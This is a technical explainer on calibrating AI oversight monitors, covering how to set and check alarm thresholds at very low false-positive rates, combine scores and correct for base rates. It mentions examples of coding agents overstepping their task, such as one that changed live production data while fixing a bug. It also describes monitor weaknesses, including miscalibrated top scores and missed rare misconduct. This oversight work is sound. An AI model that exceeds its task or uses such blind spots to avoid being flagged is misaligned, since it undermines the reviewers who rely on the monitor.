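A study would conclude that stated scores rank answers better than token probabilities if it read the token probabilities after a bare question, but the opposite if it read them after the original prompt. The method with the better AUROC changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, by a statistically significant amount, and the same number changed when Kim and Kang used ECE instead. Most of the effect came from the wording of the instruction, especially the request for only a short guess. Little came from where in the prompt the answer began.

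The free-text format probably makes this problem worse. After a bare question, a chat model might start with a full sentence, so even a correct short answer gets a low probability. When the models chose a lettered option, changing the prompt moved the difference in ECE by at most 0.057 for four of the five models. The difference still shifted a lot for Qwen3.5-9B, but the prompt never changed which score had the higher AUROC. A monitor with fixed labels resembles the lettered test, which is some reason to expect its comparisons to be steadier. The base models were less sensitive to the prompt than the instruction-tuned ones on average, but the many unusable outputs make that result uncertain.

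Chegini and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by taking both scores from one prompt. Even so, QwQ-32B's TPR after reasoning rose from 8.1% to 16.8% when they switched from their plain prompt to the one that asked for a confidence score. The ranking of the methods on the safety data is more trustworthy than the exact size of the gaps between them.

Kim and Kang also supplied answers themselves and tested stated confidence in them, which is closer to judging someone else's transcript. A correct answer got only 5.6 percentage points more confidence on average than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The two answers got the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got more in 22%. Spelling also affected stated confidence. On trivia, the usual form of a correct answer got 11 points more than an equally correct alternative form. A monitor that states its suspicion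 might likewise react to how familiar a transcript's wording is.

### Severity scores from stronger models

These comparisons hold the model fixed or use fairly small models, but an operator may have to choose between a weaker open model with accessible token probabilities and a much stronger model that can only give a written score. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) shows how well written scores can perform, comparing 16 models that read records of coding agents at work and rated the severity of any failure from 1 to 10.

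The 2,904 records came from real coding sessions into which an AI editor had inserted failures, such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions. Claude Opus 4.8's ranking of the records was the closest to the reference labels, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Other AI models had produced those labels over several rounds of scoring and review, with access to information about which failure had been inserted. The labels agreed with the judgement of Apollo Research's staff in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand, but Apollo warns that a judge may score well by sharing the labelling models' biases. Opus 4.8's ranking was closer to that of another Claude model, Sonnet 5, than to the labels, with a correlation of 0.93.

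The models used the scale differently. In one transcript, an agent asked to fix a bug also ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. The reference severity was 8, but GPT-5.5 gave it 7, Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2, on the grounds that little harm had resulted. In another, an agent committed a website token that is public by design. The reference severity was 2, but GPT-5.4 Nano gave it 8. A rule such as "review everything rated 7 or higher" would select different transcripts depending on the model.

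Extended thinking raised the correlation by 0.06 to 0.09 for several small models and hardly changed it for the strongest. Every model had to write a detailed justification in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without reasoning.

Averaging ratings from different models worked better than averaging repeated ratings from one model, because repetition removes random variation but keeps the model's bias. The best three-model average reached a correlation of 0.92, though Apollo Research chose those three models using the same data. Averages also take fractional values, which gives an operator more thresholds to choose from.

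The study did not measure token scores, TPRs or FPRs, and all its judges appear to be post-trained assistants. A correlation of 0.90 is strong for the ranking as a whole, but the ranking could be much weaker at the low FPRs where a strict monitor would use it. QwQ-32B's token and stated scores correlated at 0.86 and still differed threefold in TPR at 1% FPR.

### When a coarse score beats a fine one

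A strong model's coarse score beats a weaker model's fine token score when few enough benign transcripts receive its top values. Suppose a strong model rates transcripts from 1 to 10. It gives a 10 to 0.5% of benign transcripts and 45% of bad ones, and a 9 to another 3% of benign ones and another 35% of bad ones. The weaker model's token score has a TPR of 35% at an FPR of 1% and 15% at an FPR of 0.1%. Flagging only the strong model's 10s catches more bad transcripts than the token score if the FPR limit is 1%, but it exceeds a limit of 0.1%.

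If the operator allows a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, flagging every transcript that the strong model scores 10 catches 45% of the bad ones at an FPR of 0.5%. At this limit, the strong model's coarse score is much better than the weaker model's score. If the limit is 0.1%, no threshold on the strong model's scale is strict enough. Flagging a random fifth of the 10s would meet the limit but catch only 9% of the bad transcripts, compared with 15% for the weaker model.

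CovidQA is a real example of the first kind. The scores after reasoning were polarised, but the judgements behind them were so accurate that this hardly mattered at 1%. On most of the safety datasets, many benign cases scored at the top of the scale, and the finer score performed better. An operator can tell which situation applies by checking what share of benign transcripts the strong model gives its highest rating.

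The operator could also combine the two scores by ranking transcripts by the strong model's rating and using the weaker model's log-odds to break ties. Suppose that, among transcripts rated 10, a log-odds threshold keeps 60% of the bad ones and 20% of the benign ones. Flagging only the transcripts it keeps gives a TPR of 27% at an FPR of 0.1%, better than either model achieves alone.

This works only if the weaker model can tell apart the cases that the strong model could not. Both models may misjudge the same benign transcript for the same reason. Apollo Research found that the errors of Claude models were strongly correlated with one another, as were those of two GPT models, which suggests taking the second score from a different model family. A base model could produce that score in a single forward pass, and its errors might differ even more because it has had no preference training.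 None of these studies tried that combination.

Cost may favour the reverse order, in which operators score everything with a cheap token score and send only the highest-ranking transcripts to a strong model. Opus 4.8 cost about $0.42 per record in Apollo Research's test, so few operators could run it on all of their traffic. The first threshold can be fairly loose, because the strong model will clear many of the false alarms. But it has to be loose enough to let the bad transcripts through, since the strong model never sees transcripts below the threshold.

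## What calibration adds when choosing a threshold

An operator can set a monitor's threshold based on the false-positive rate that reviewers can handle, or based on how bad false alarms are compared with misses. Calibration helps only with the second method, which requires calibrated probabilities.

To set a threshold by FPR, the operator scores a large sample of benign transcripts and picks the value that, say, 0.1% of them exceed. Rescaling the scores would change the threshold but not which transcripts it flags. The operator doesn't need to know how common misconduct is. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) sets thresholds this way because the FPR depends only on the scores of benign transcripts.

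### Choosing a threshold by cost

Suppose a transcript has a probability $p$ of being bad. Flagging it wastes the cost of a false alarm, $C_{FP}$, with probability $1-p$. Ignoring it incurs the cost of a miss, $C_{FN}$, with probability $p$. Flagging is cheaper when $(1-p)\,C_{FP}<p\,C_{FN}$, which gives the rule

$$p>\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to Elkan. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.8. In monitoring, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, and the operator should review a transcript even if it is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

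The threshold can also vary between transcripts. A miss might be 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm when an agent can change a live database, but only ten times as bad when it works in an isolated test environment. The thresholds are then about 0.0001 and 0.09. With calibrated scores, the operator can use both thresholds with the same monitor without collecting new labels.

The rule needs scores that are correct as probabilities, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out. If the threshold is 0.001 and a monitor's scores near it are ten times too high, transcripts at the threshold have only a one-in-10,000 chance of being bad. Reviewers would read about 10,000 of them to find one bad case, when the costs justify reading only 1,000.

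For a single decision, though, the scores need to be right only near the threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that everywhere else the order of the cases is enough. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give an example with a threshold of 0.5. Half the forecasts are 0.4 and half are 0.6, but the event happens 20% of the time when the forecast is 0.4 and 80% of the time when it is 0.6. The ECE is 0.2, but correcting the forecasts wouldn't change any decision.

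An operator with enough labelled transcripts can also choose a threshold without calibration, by adding up the costs at every possible threshold and picking the one with the lowest total. This requires many bad transcripts, and the operator has to repeat the calculation whenever the costs or the base rate change.

### Forecasting false alarms

Calibrated scores also allow an operator to predict a monitor's errors before anyone has reviewed a transcript. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) describes the method. A flagged transcript with a score of $p$ has a $1-p$ chance of being a false alarm, so

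$$\text{expected false alarms}=\sum_{\text{flagged}}(1-p_i),\qquad \text{expected misses}=\sum_{\text{not flagged}}p_i$$

If 200 flagged transcripts have an average score of 0.3, the operator can expect 60 correct flags and 140 false alarms. The average score therefore predicts precision, the share of flags that are correct. The error in this prediction is at most the largest calibration error among those scores, a bound that *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) uses.

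The forecast of misses is much more sensitive to small calibration errors. Suppose a million unflagged transcripts include ten bad ones, so a calibrated monitor's scores on them would average 0.00001. If the scores average 0.0001 instead, the forecast is 100 misses. An error of 0.00009 is too small to see on an ordinary calibration plot.

*Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) studies a related problem in statistics, where researchers run thousands of tests without knowing which effects are real. They can check calibration without labels because they know how the results are distributed when there is no effect. Similarly, if a threshold flags 0.1% of benign transcripts but 0.3% of live traffic, about two-thirds of the live flags should be bad, assuming that benign traffic hasn't changed. This estimate fails when misconduct is very rare. Four bad transcripts couldn't be detected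 among 1,000 false alarms, because the number of false alarms typically varies by about 30 by chance.

### Comparing and combining monitors

Suppose one monitor checks coding-agent transcripts, of which one in 1,000 is bad, and another checks customer-service chats, of which one in 100,000 is bad. Both have a TPR of 40% at an FPR of 0.1%. About 29% of the flagged coding transcripts are bad, compared with 0.4% of the flagged chats. An operator who treated the two sets of flags alike would waste reviewers' time on the chats, whereas calibrated probabilities would rank the coding transcripts first.

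Calibration can improve detection when several monitors feed one queue, because rescaling one monitor's scores changes where its transcripts rank among those from the other monitors, even though it keeps that monitor's own transcripts in the same order.

Two calibrated monitors can also score the same transcript. If their scores are independent among bad transcripts and among benign ones, the combined log-odds are

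$$d=d_1+d_2-d_{\pi}$$

where $d_{\pi}$ is the log-odds of the base rate, which would otherwise count twice. With a base rate of one in 1,000, two scores of 0.1 combine to 0.92, because each monitor has raised the odds of misconduct by a factor of 111. But if both reacted to the same alarming phrase, the second score adds nothing and the answer is still 0.1. Checking for this requires labelled transcripts.

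Combining detectors' flags instead of their scores quickly uses up reviewers' time. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, reports that seven detectors, each set to a 10% false positive rate, together produce a review rate of 47%. The benchmark therefore sets the limit on the combined score.

### Correcting for the base rate

All these uses assume that the scores are calibrated on the operator's own traffic. Test sets often contain as many bad transcripts as benign ones, while in real traffic one in 10,000 might be bad. If $\pi$ is the base rate in the test set and $\pi'$ the base rate in traffic, a score $p$ that is right on the test set becomes $p'$:

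$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Moving from a balanced test set to a base rate of one in 10,000 divides the odds by 9,999, so a score of 0.9 becomes about 0.0009.

| Score that is right when half the cases are bad | Probability when one in 10,000 is bad |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0098 |
| 0.999 | 0.091 |
| 0.9999 | 0.5 |
| 0.99999 | 0.91 |

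A transcript needs a test-set score of about 0.91 to reach the cost threshold of 0.001, and a score of 0.9999 to be as likely bad as benign. Storing scores in the BF16 number format, which rounds every score above 0.998 to 1, would erase most of the useful range. The correction subtracts 9.2 from the log-odds of every score, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

The formula is exact only if the bad transcripts in traffic resemble those in the test set, and the benign ones do too, so that only the share of each class changes. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift. Monitoring will often break this assumption. Misconduct that researchers wrote for a test may be more obvious than real misconduct, and ordinary traffic includes strange but legitimate work, such as a security team testing stolen passwords. If a score of 0.9 is ten times as common among benign transcripts in traffic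 as among those in the test set, the corrected probability is 0.00009, not 0.0009.

The formula also needs the old base rate. For a base model, this is whatever rate the prompt implies. The operator can't observe that rate, so they have to estimate the size of the shift from labelled transcripts. For a fine-tuned monitor, the old rate is the share of bad cases in the training data. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of methods for balancing training data, cites a 2022 study by Goorbergh and colleagues in which balancing made logistic regression models greatly overestimate the rare class. Balancing didn't raise the models' AUROC, and it improved the trade-off between the two kinds of error only as much as moving the threshold did. The review also cites later work in which recalibration couldn't always repair the damage.

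The new base rate is harder to find. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) estimates it from unlabelled cases by finding the class shares that make the observed scores most likely. This can work when a disease becomes several times more common, but when only ten transcripts in a million are bad, a slight error in the assumed distribution of benign scores would affect the estimate more than the bad transcripts do. Most operators will have to guess the base rate, and a guess that is ten times too high makes the small probabilities about ten times too high.

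### What reviewers would face

Suppose agents take one million actions a day, of which ten are bad, and a monitor has an FPR of 0.1% and a TPR of 40%. It raises about 1,000 false alarms and catches four bad actions, so 0.4% of its flags are correct. At five minutes each, the reviews take 84 hours a day, or the work of ten or eleven full-time reviewers.

On a test set with equal numbers of bad and benign actions, 99.8% of the same monitor's flags would be right. Its F1 would be 0.57, compared with 0.008 in the traffic above. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 because benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does.

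The reviews may still be worthwhile. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the four catches offset 4,000 false alarms, and the monitor raises only 1,000. Now suppose that a looser threshold raises the FPR to 1% and the TPR to 60%. The monitor catches two more bad actions, which offset 2,000 false alarms, but it raises about 9,000 more. The operator should keep the stricter threshold. The looser one would be worse than having no monitor, because its six catches offset only 6,000 of its roughly 10,000 false alarms.

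The acceptable FPR depends heavily on how often a monitor decides. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) considers an industrial plant detector that decides every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. At that rate, an FPR of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day, and 1% produces about 29.

The choice of threshold also depends on whether false alarms are counted per action or per task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that operators should set the limit on false alarms per task, because an interruption disrupts the task. False alarms add up over the steps of a task, so the limit per action has to be much stricter than the limit per task.

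### How review capacity sets the limit

An organisation often starts from the number of transcripts its staff can read. A team that can review 50 out of a million transcripts a day needs an FPR of about 0.005%. Pramod and colleagues also say that review capacity, rather than a precision target, determines the FPR. Their benchmark allows an FPR of up to 10%, which would mean 100,000 false alarms a day in this example, so its detection rates can't show how well a monitor would work at this volume. One of their monitor designs couldn't meet even the 10% limit on one set of attacks, because it gave about a quarter of benign transcripts its highest score.

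When the relative harms of misses and false alarms justify reviewing 1,000 transcripts but staff can review only 50, they should read the 50 highest-ranked, and calibration again makes no difference to what they catch. Calibration can help estimate the benefit of adding staff. For example, if the next transcript in the queue has a 2% chance of being bad and a miss is as harmful as 1,000 false alarms, the expected benefit of reviewing it is about 20 times the harm of a false alarm.

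OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with a post-trained model that reads each interaction within 30 minutes and assigns a severity level, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. OpenAI says that the monitor covered tens of millions of records in about five months and that about 1,000 conversations went to human reviewers, many of them OpenAI's own deliberate tests. That is fewer than one conversation per 10,000 records. This rate isn't an FPR, because OpenAI has not said how many of the other reviewed conversations were false alarms.

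A monitor's flags may pass through further filters before they reach reviewers. If a second filter removes 95% of the 1,000 false alarms and one of the four catches, reviewers read 53 transcripts, three of them bad. The TPR of the whole process falls from 40% to 30%. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag simulated attacks without reporting what share of those attacks reach a person. GovAI recommends that companies publish that share, along with the share that reviewers then escalate.

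### Why a low ECE says little about the highest scores

ECE weights each bin by its share of the cases, so a bin with 0.1% of the cases can add at most 0.001. In the example of a million actions, the 1,004 flagged ones make up about 0.1%. If the monitor scored each of them 0.9 when only 0.4% are bad, they would add just 0.0009 to the ECE. A monitor that scored every action zero would catch no bad actions, yet its ECE would be only 0.00001.

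Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, give a general bound. For any range of scores,

$$\text{average error in the range}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{ECE}}{\text{share of cases in the range}}$$

where the average error is the gap between the mean score and the share of bad cases. With an ECE of 0.01 and 0.1% of the cases, the bound is 10, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1. To guarantee that flagged scores are right to within 0.1 on average, the ECE would have to be at most 0.0001. The ECE that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 before post-training was 0.007.

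Rossellini and colleagues also prove that a low ECE limits the loss from bad decisions, but the limit rises as errors become more serious. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, an ECE of 0.01 guarantees only that the loss from miscalibration is at most about ten false alarms per transcript, whereas flagging everything would produce at most one. If ten transcripts in a million are bad, the guaranteed limit is lower than the loss from never flagging anything only if the ECE is below 0.00001, the base rate.

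Binning can also hide errors near the threshold. With ten bins of equal width, the lowest covers every score from 0 to 0.1, including the cost threshold of 0.001, so scores that are too high on one side of the threshold can cancel scores that are too low on the other. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) give an example in which 450 predictions with a confidence of 0.52 are all wrong and 550 with a confidence of 0.58 are all right, yet the ECE is only 0.003 because they share a bin. They also note that the difference between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 can matter far more for rare events than a small difference in the middle of the scale.

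Measuring calibration separately for each class reveals some errors that an overall measure misses. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Nixon and colleagues found that one recalibration method lowered an image classifier's ECE from 0.067 to 0.015, but lowered the class-by-class version only from 0.224 to 0.181. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes similar findings by Wallace and Dahabreh, who saw models underestimate the probability of a rare class while their overall calibration looked good.

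Wallace and Dahabreh propose computing the Brier score separately for positive and negative cases. For a monitor, this would reveal errors on bad transcripts that an average over mostly benign transcripts can hide. But it also penalises a calibrated monitor for giving a low score to a bad transcript that looks harmless, so a poor result doesn't prove that the monitor is miscalibrated.

Unusual inputs may need separate checks too. *Beyond Confidence* (2023) found that predictions on atypical inputs were less accurate than predictions made with similar confidence on typical ones. A monitor may often give its highest scores to atypical transcripts. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which tested language models on diagnosing rare diseases, a 32-billion-parameter model's ECE rose from 0.42 on the less rare diseases to 0.73 on the rarest. The AUROC of its average log-probability fell from 0.79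 to 0.36, so on the rarest diseases the model tended to give its wrong answers higher probabilities than its right ones.

A more direct measure is the share of all test cases that a guard model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Lek and colleagues, who built LLaDA-Guard, found that Qwen3Guard ranked cases well but made many more of these errors than LLaDA-Guard. In monitoring, the share should be calculated among flagged cases, because 1,000 confident false alarms are only 0.1% of a million actions.

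All of these measures are less reliable when there are few high scores. *EVEREST* (2026), a model that forecasts solar flares, gave only eight test cases a probability above 0.8. All eight were flares, and since the forecasts were between 0.80 and 0.83, the ECE for this group was 0.188. Yet a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving these probabilities would also see eight flares out of eight about one time in five. The maximum calibration error, which takes the worst bin instead of the average, has the same weakness. *Socrates Loss* (2026) leaves it out because sparse bins make it unstable.

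Reviewers can gradually supply the missing data, since they give a verdict on every transcript they read. The operator can compare the average score of the flagged transcripts with the share that reviewers confirm. In the example, a month of reviews would cover about 30,000 flags, including 120 bad actions, which is enough to show that a monitor is overconfident if its flagged scores average 0.9. To count bad actions below the threshold, reviewers would also have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. With six bad actions a day among nearly a million of these, they would have to read over 160,000 to expect to find one.

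## Setting and checking a threshold at very low false-positive rates

A team that can review 50 of a million daily transcripts needs a threshold that only about one benign transcript in 20,000 exceeds. The team can find this threshold by scoring a large sample of benign transcripts, and the scores don't have to be calibrated. Getting enough data is difficult, since a sample of 1,000 benign transcripts will probably contain none that score this high.

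### From benign transcripts to a threshold

The operator first fixes the model, the prompt, the labels and the rule for combining step scores. They then collect benign transcripts from the deployment that the monitor will watch and compute each transcript's log-odds, leaving the values unrounded so that ties don't limit the choice of threshold. They set the threshold at a high quantile of these scores. To check it, they score a second benign set, ideally from a later week, and count how many transcripts the monitor flags.

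A threshold set at the value that exactly 0.1% of the sample exceeds often has a true false-positive rate (FPR) above 0.1%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and set a threshold on each this way, with a target FPR of 5%. Only about half the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the FPR over several parts of the data, did no better.

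### How many benign transcripts are needed

Tong and colleagues' method chooses a threshold that meets the target false-positive rate with a stated confidence. It belongs to Neyman–Pearson classification, which limits one kind of error and then minimizes the other.

Let $c$ be the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all benign transcripts exceeds. The operator doesn't know $c$, but a threshold below it gives too many false alarms. Suppose the operator uses the highest of $n$ benign scores as the threshold and flags only transcripts that score above it. This threshold is too low only if all $n$ scores fall below $c$. Each does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so for independent transcripts the chance of failure is $(1-\alpha)^n$. Keeping it to 5% requires

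$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

| Target FPR | Benign transcripts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.005% | 59,914 |

The last row applies to a team that can review 50 of every million transcripts. A service that produces a million transcripts a day reaches 60,000 in about an hour and a half, but a sample from one morning would miss work that agents do only at night or at the end of the month.

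Using the highest score is often stricter than necessary. With 2,995 transcripts, the true FPR averages about 0.03%, a third of what the operator allowed, and the monitor misses bad transcripts as a result. A larger sample allows a lower position in the list. If the threshold is the $k$-th score counting from the lowest, it is too low only when at least $k$ of the $n$ scores fall below $c$. The probability of that is

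$$v(k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\alpha^{\,n-j}$$

The operator picks the smallest $k$ for which $v(k)$ is at most 5%. The table shows the result for a target of 0.1%. Its last column assumes that benign and bad log-odds follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations and means three standard deviations apart. Under this assumption, a threshold with an FPR of exactly 0.1% would have a TPR of 46%.

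| Benign transcripts | Threshold | Average true FPR | TPR at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | Highest score | 0.033% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 5th highest | 0.050% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 21st highest | 0.070% | 42% |
| 100,000 | 84th highest | 0.084% | 44% |

With 10,000 transcripts, the obvious threshold for a 0.1% FPR would leave ten scores above it. By the same formula, its true FPR would have a 58% chance of exceeding 0.1%.

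The guarantee holds however good or bad the monitor is. As *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out, the data used to train the scoring function affect how many bad cases it misses, but not the control of false positives. A prompted base model needs no such training, so the operator can use nearly all the benign transcripts to set the threshold, leaving out only those that appear in the prompt or were used to choose it.

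A similar calculation applies to the second benign set. If the monitor flags 3 of 10,000 held-out transcripts, the operator can be 95% confident that the FPR is below 0.078%. If it flags none of 2,995, the upper limit is 0.1%.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal inference is a related approach that gives each transcript a p-value by comparing its score with those of $n$ benign transcripts. For a transcript with score $s$,

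$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of benign scores at or above }s}{n+1}$$

Flagging every transcript with $p\le 0.001$ keeps the FPR to 0.1% on average. With $n$ benign transcripts, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so this threshold needs only 999 of them, a third as many as the method of Tong and colleagues requires.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that the guarantee holds on average over all the benign sets an operator might have drawn. Each operator has only one set, and an unlucky set makes every later p-value too small. With 999 transcripts, about 37% of operators would end up with a false-positive rate above 0.1%. The paper also constructs p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of operators, though they detect somewhat fewer outliers.

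P-values computed from the same benign set also depend on one another, which matters when an operator combines them. Suppose the operator uses Fisher's method, a standard way to pool p-values, to check whether a day's traffic contains anything bad. Bates and colleagues show that if the day has three times as many transcripts as the benign set, a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time does so about 20% of the time.

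The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can also use conformal p-values to limit the share of flags that are false. Let $m$ be the number of transcripts and $q$ the acceptable share of false flags. The procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $kq/m$, and flags the transcripts with the $k$ smallest. Bates and colleagues prove that the limit holds on average even though the p-values are dependent. But to flag ten transcripts out of a million with $q$ at 50%, the tenth-smallest p-value must be at most 0.000005, which requires about 200,000 benign transcripts.

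### Estimating how much misconduct the threshold catches

Estimating the TPR requires known bad transcripts, which are usually scarce. If the monitor catches 16 of 40, the estimate is 40%, but the 95% binomial interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 26% to 55%. With 160 of 400, it runs from 35% to 45%. Even catching all 20 of 20 bad transcripts shows only that the TPR is above 86%, with 95% confidence. These intervals account only for chance, not for differences between the test cases and real misconduct.

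Reporting the AUROC instead can be misleading, even though it uses every case. Research on membership inference shows why. A membership inference attack is an attempt to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Two attacks can have the same average accuracy when one identifies a few people with near certainty and the other is slightly better than guessing about everyone. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue that the first is a serious breach of privacy, while the second is practically useless.

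Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack on an image classifier that classifies examples with a low loss as training data. When half the examples were from the training data, the attack was right about 60% of the time, but its true-positive rate (TPR) was zero at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%. Another attack was right only 53.5% of the time but had a TPR of 2.2% at the same FPR, and their own attack reached 8.4%. They recommend reporting the TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes so that low FPRs are visible.

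The lowest false-positive rate, 0.001%, was hard to measure. Each classifier had about 25,000 images outside its training data, so a single false positive meant an FPR of 0.004%. Each attack was run ten times, but the runs drew on the same collection of images, so the results at 0.001% are less certain than those at 0.1%.

Carlini and colleagues also convert the model's probability $p$ for the correct label to $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is approximately normally distributed. Different versions of the score had similar AUROCs, between 68% and 72%, but their TPRs at low FPRs differed by orders of magnitude. The scale matters because their attack compares each example's score with what would be typical for that example. For a monitor with one threshold, the conversion doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the top of the score distribution easier to model.

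Computing the conversion with $1-p$ loses precision when $p$ is close to 1. Carlini and colleagues got better results by instead summing the probabilities of the other labels and taking the logarithm of that sum. A monitor can avoid the problem in the same way by subtracting the log-probability of " No" from that of " Yes".

### Extrapolating when data run short

An operator with 3,000 benign transcripts cannot use the methods above for a target false-positive rate of 0.01%. The conformal threshold becomes infinite, so the monitor would flag nothing. One alternative is to fit a curve to the highest benign scores and extend it to the target rate.

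Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate rare floods, supplies the curve. Under mild conditions, the scores above a high enough starting point $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(S>y)\approx P(S>u)\left(1+\xi\,\frac{y-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ describes how far scores typically extend above $u$, and the shape $\xi$ describes how quickly the tail thins out. A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail, a negative one means that scores have an upper limit, and $\xi=0$ gives an exponential tail. Solving for the score that a share $\alpha$ of benign transcripts exceeds gives the threshold

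$$t=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{P(S>u)}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi}-1\right]$$

Suppose 5% of the 3,000 transcripts have log-odds above 0, and the fit gives a scale of 1.3 and a shape of 0. The threshold for an FPR of 0.01% is then 8.1. With only 150 scores above 0, the standard error of the shape is about 0.08. A shape of −0.1 would put the threshold at 6.0, and a shape of 0.1 would put it at 11.2. If the true shape is 0.1 and the operator uses 8.1, the FPR is 0.04%, four times the target.

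Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, tested such estimates on simulated samples of 1,000 to 10,000 cases. They estimated thresholds that only one case in 1,000 to one in 100,000 would exceed. The simple estimate was often too low when the sample was small and the target rate was low. They recommend using the upper end of a confidence interval for the threshold instead. To keep the overall error at $\alpha$, one can estimate the threshold that a share $\alpha/2$ of cases exceeds, using an interval that fails with probability $\alpha/2$.

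This was safer in nearly every setting, though often stricter than necessary. The most cautious way of computing the interval also failed numerically in up to 85% of runs with 1,000 cases, but never with 10,000. The method therefore still needs a good sample, though it can get somewhat more out of one.

The choice of starting point also adds uncertainty. If it is too low, the fit includes scores to which the theory doesn't apply, but raising it leaves fewer scores to fit. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) also describes a trade-off between fitting the available data well and extrapolating beyond them. An operator can repeat the fit with several starting points and see whether the threshold changes. They can also fit the curve on part of the data, predict the threshold for an FPR of 1%, and check the prediction on the rest.

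These checks cover only the range where there is data. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) uses this kind of fit to set alarm thresholds for data streams. It tests the fit at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, but not at rates too low to measure directly from the sample. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) calls the result "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee".

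A fitted curve can underestimate the FPR if the sample misses a rare kind of harmless work. Suppose one benign transcript in 5,000 comes from a security team testing stolen passwords, and these transcripts always get very high scores. A sample of 3,000 benign transcripts has a 55% chance of containing none of them. The curve would then describe only ordinary work, and however well it fitted the sample, the real FPR would be at least 0.02%, twice the target.

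Some evidence suggests that the tails of language-model probabilities can be predictable. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that a request for dangerous information would produce a harmful output. They fitted a straight line, on a transformed scale, to the ten highest probabilities among 100 to 1,000 requests, and used it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some errors must have been much larger than a factor of ten.

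The four models included the base versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, but the overall figures pool them with the post-trained versions. The probabilities also concerned what a model would write, not how a monitor would score it. If a forecast for a monitor were too low, the operator would set the threshold too low and get more false alarms than planned.

### What breaks the guarantee

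All these methods assume that the benign sample and future benign traffic are independent draws from the same source, but steps from the same transcript are not independent. Suppose an operator has 3,000 benign steps from only 30 transcripts. If steps in the same transcript tend to score high together, the sample provides little more information than 30 independent cases. Setting the threshold at the highest score would then guarantee only an FPR below about 10%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent steps would support. The operator should therefore give each transcript a single score and count transcripts instead of steps. Even whole transcripts can depend on one another if many come from the same customer or the same automated task.

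Mistakes in the benign labels can shift the threshold either way. If six of 10,000 transcripts labeled benign actually contain misconduct and have the highest scores, a threshold set at the fifth-highest score will be too high. The FPR stays under its limit, but the monitor misses misconduct it could have caught.

The opposite mistake is to remove harmless transcripts from the sample. Suppose reviewers remove the 20 most alarming transcripts, all of them harmless. Similar transcripts will make up 0.2% of live traffic, and the monitor will probably flag nearly all of them. With the other false alarms, the FPR would then be about 0.25% instead of less than 0.1%. Reviewers should read the highest-scoring transcripts in the sample and remove only those they can confirm as bad.

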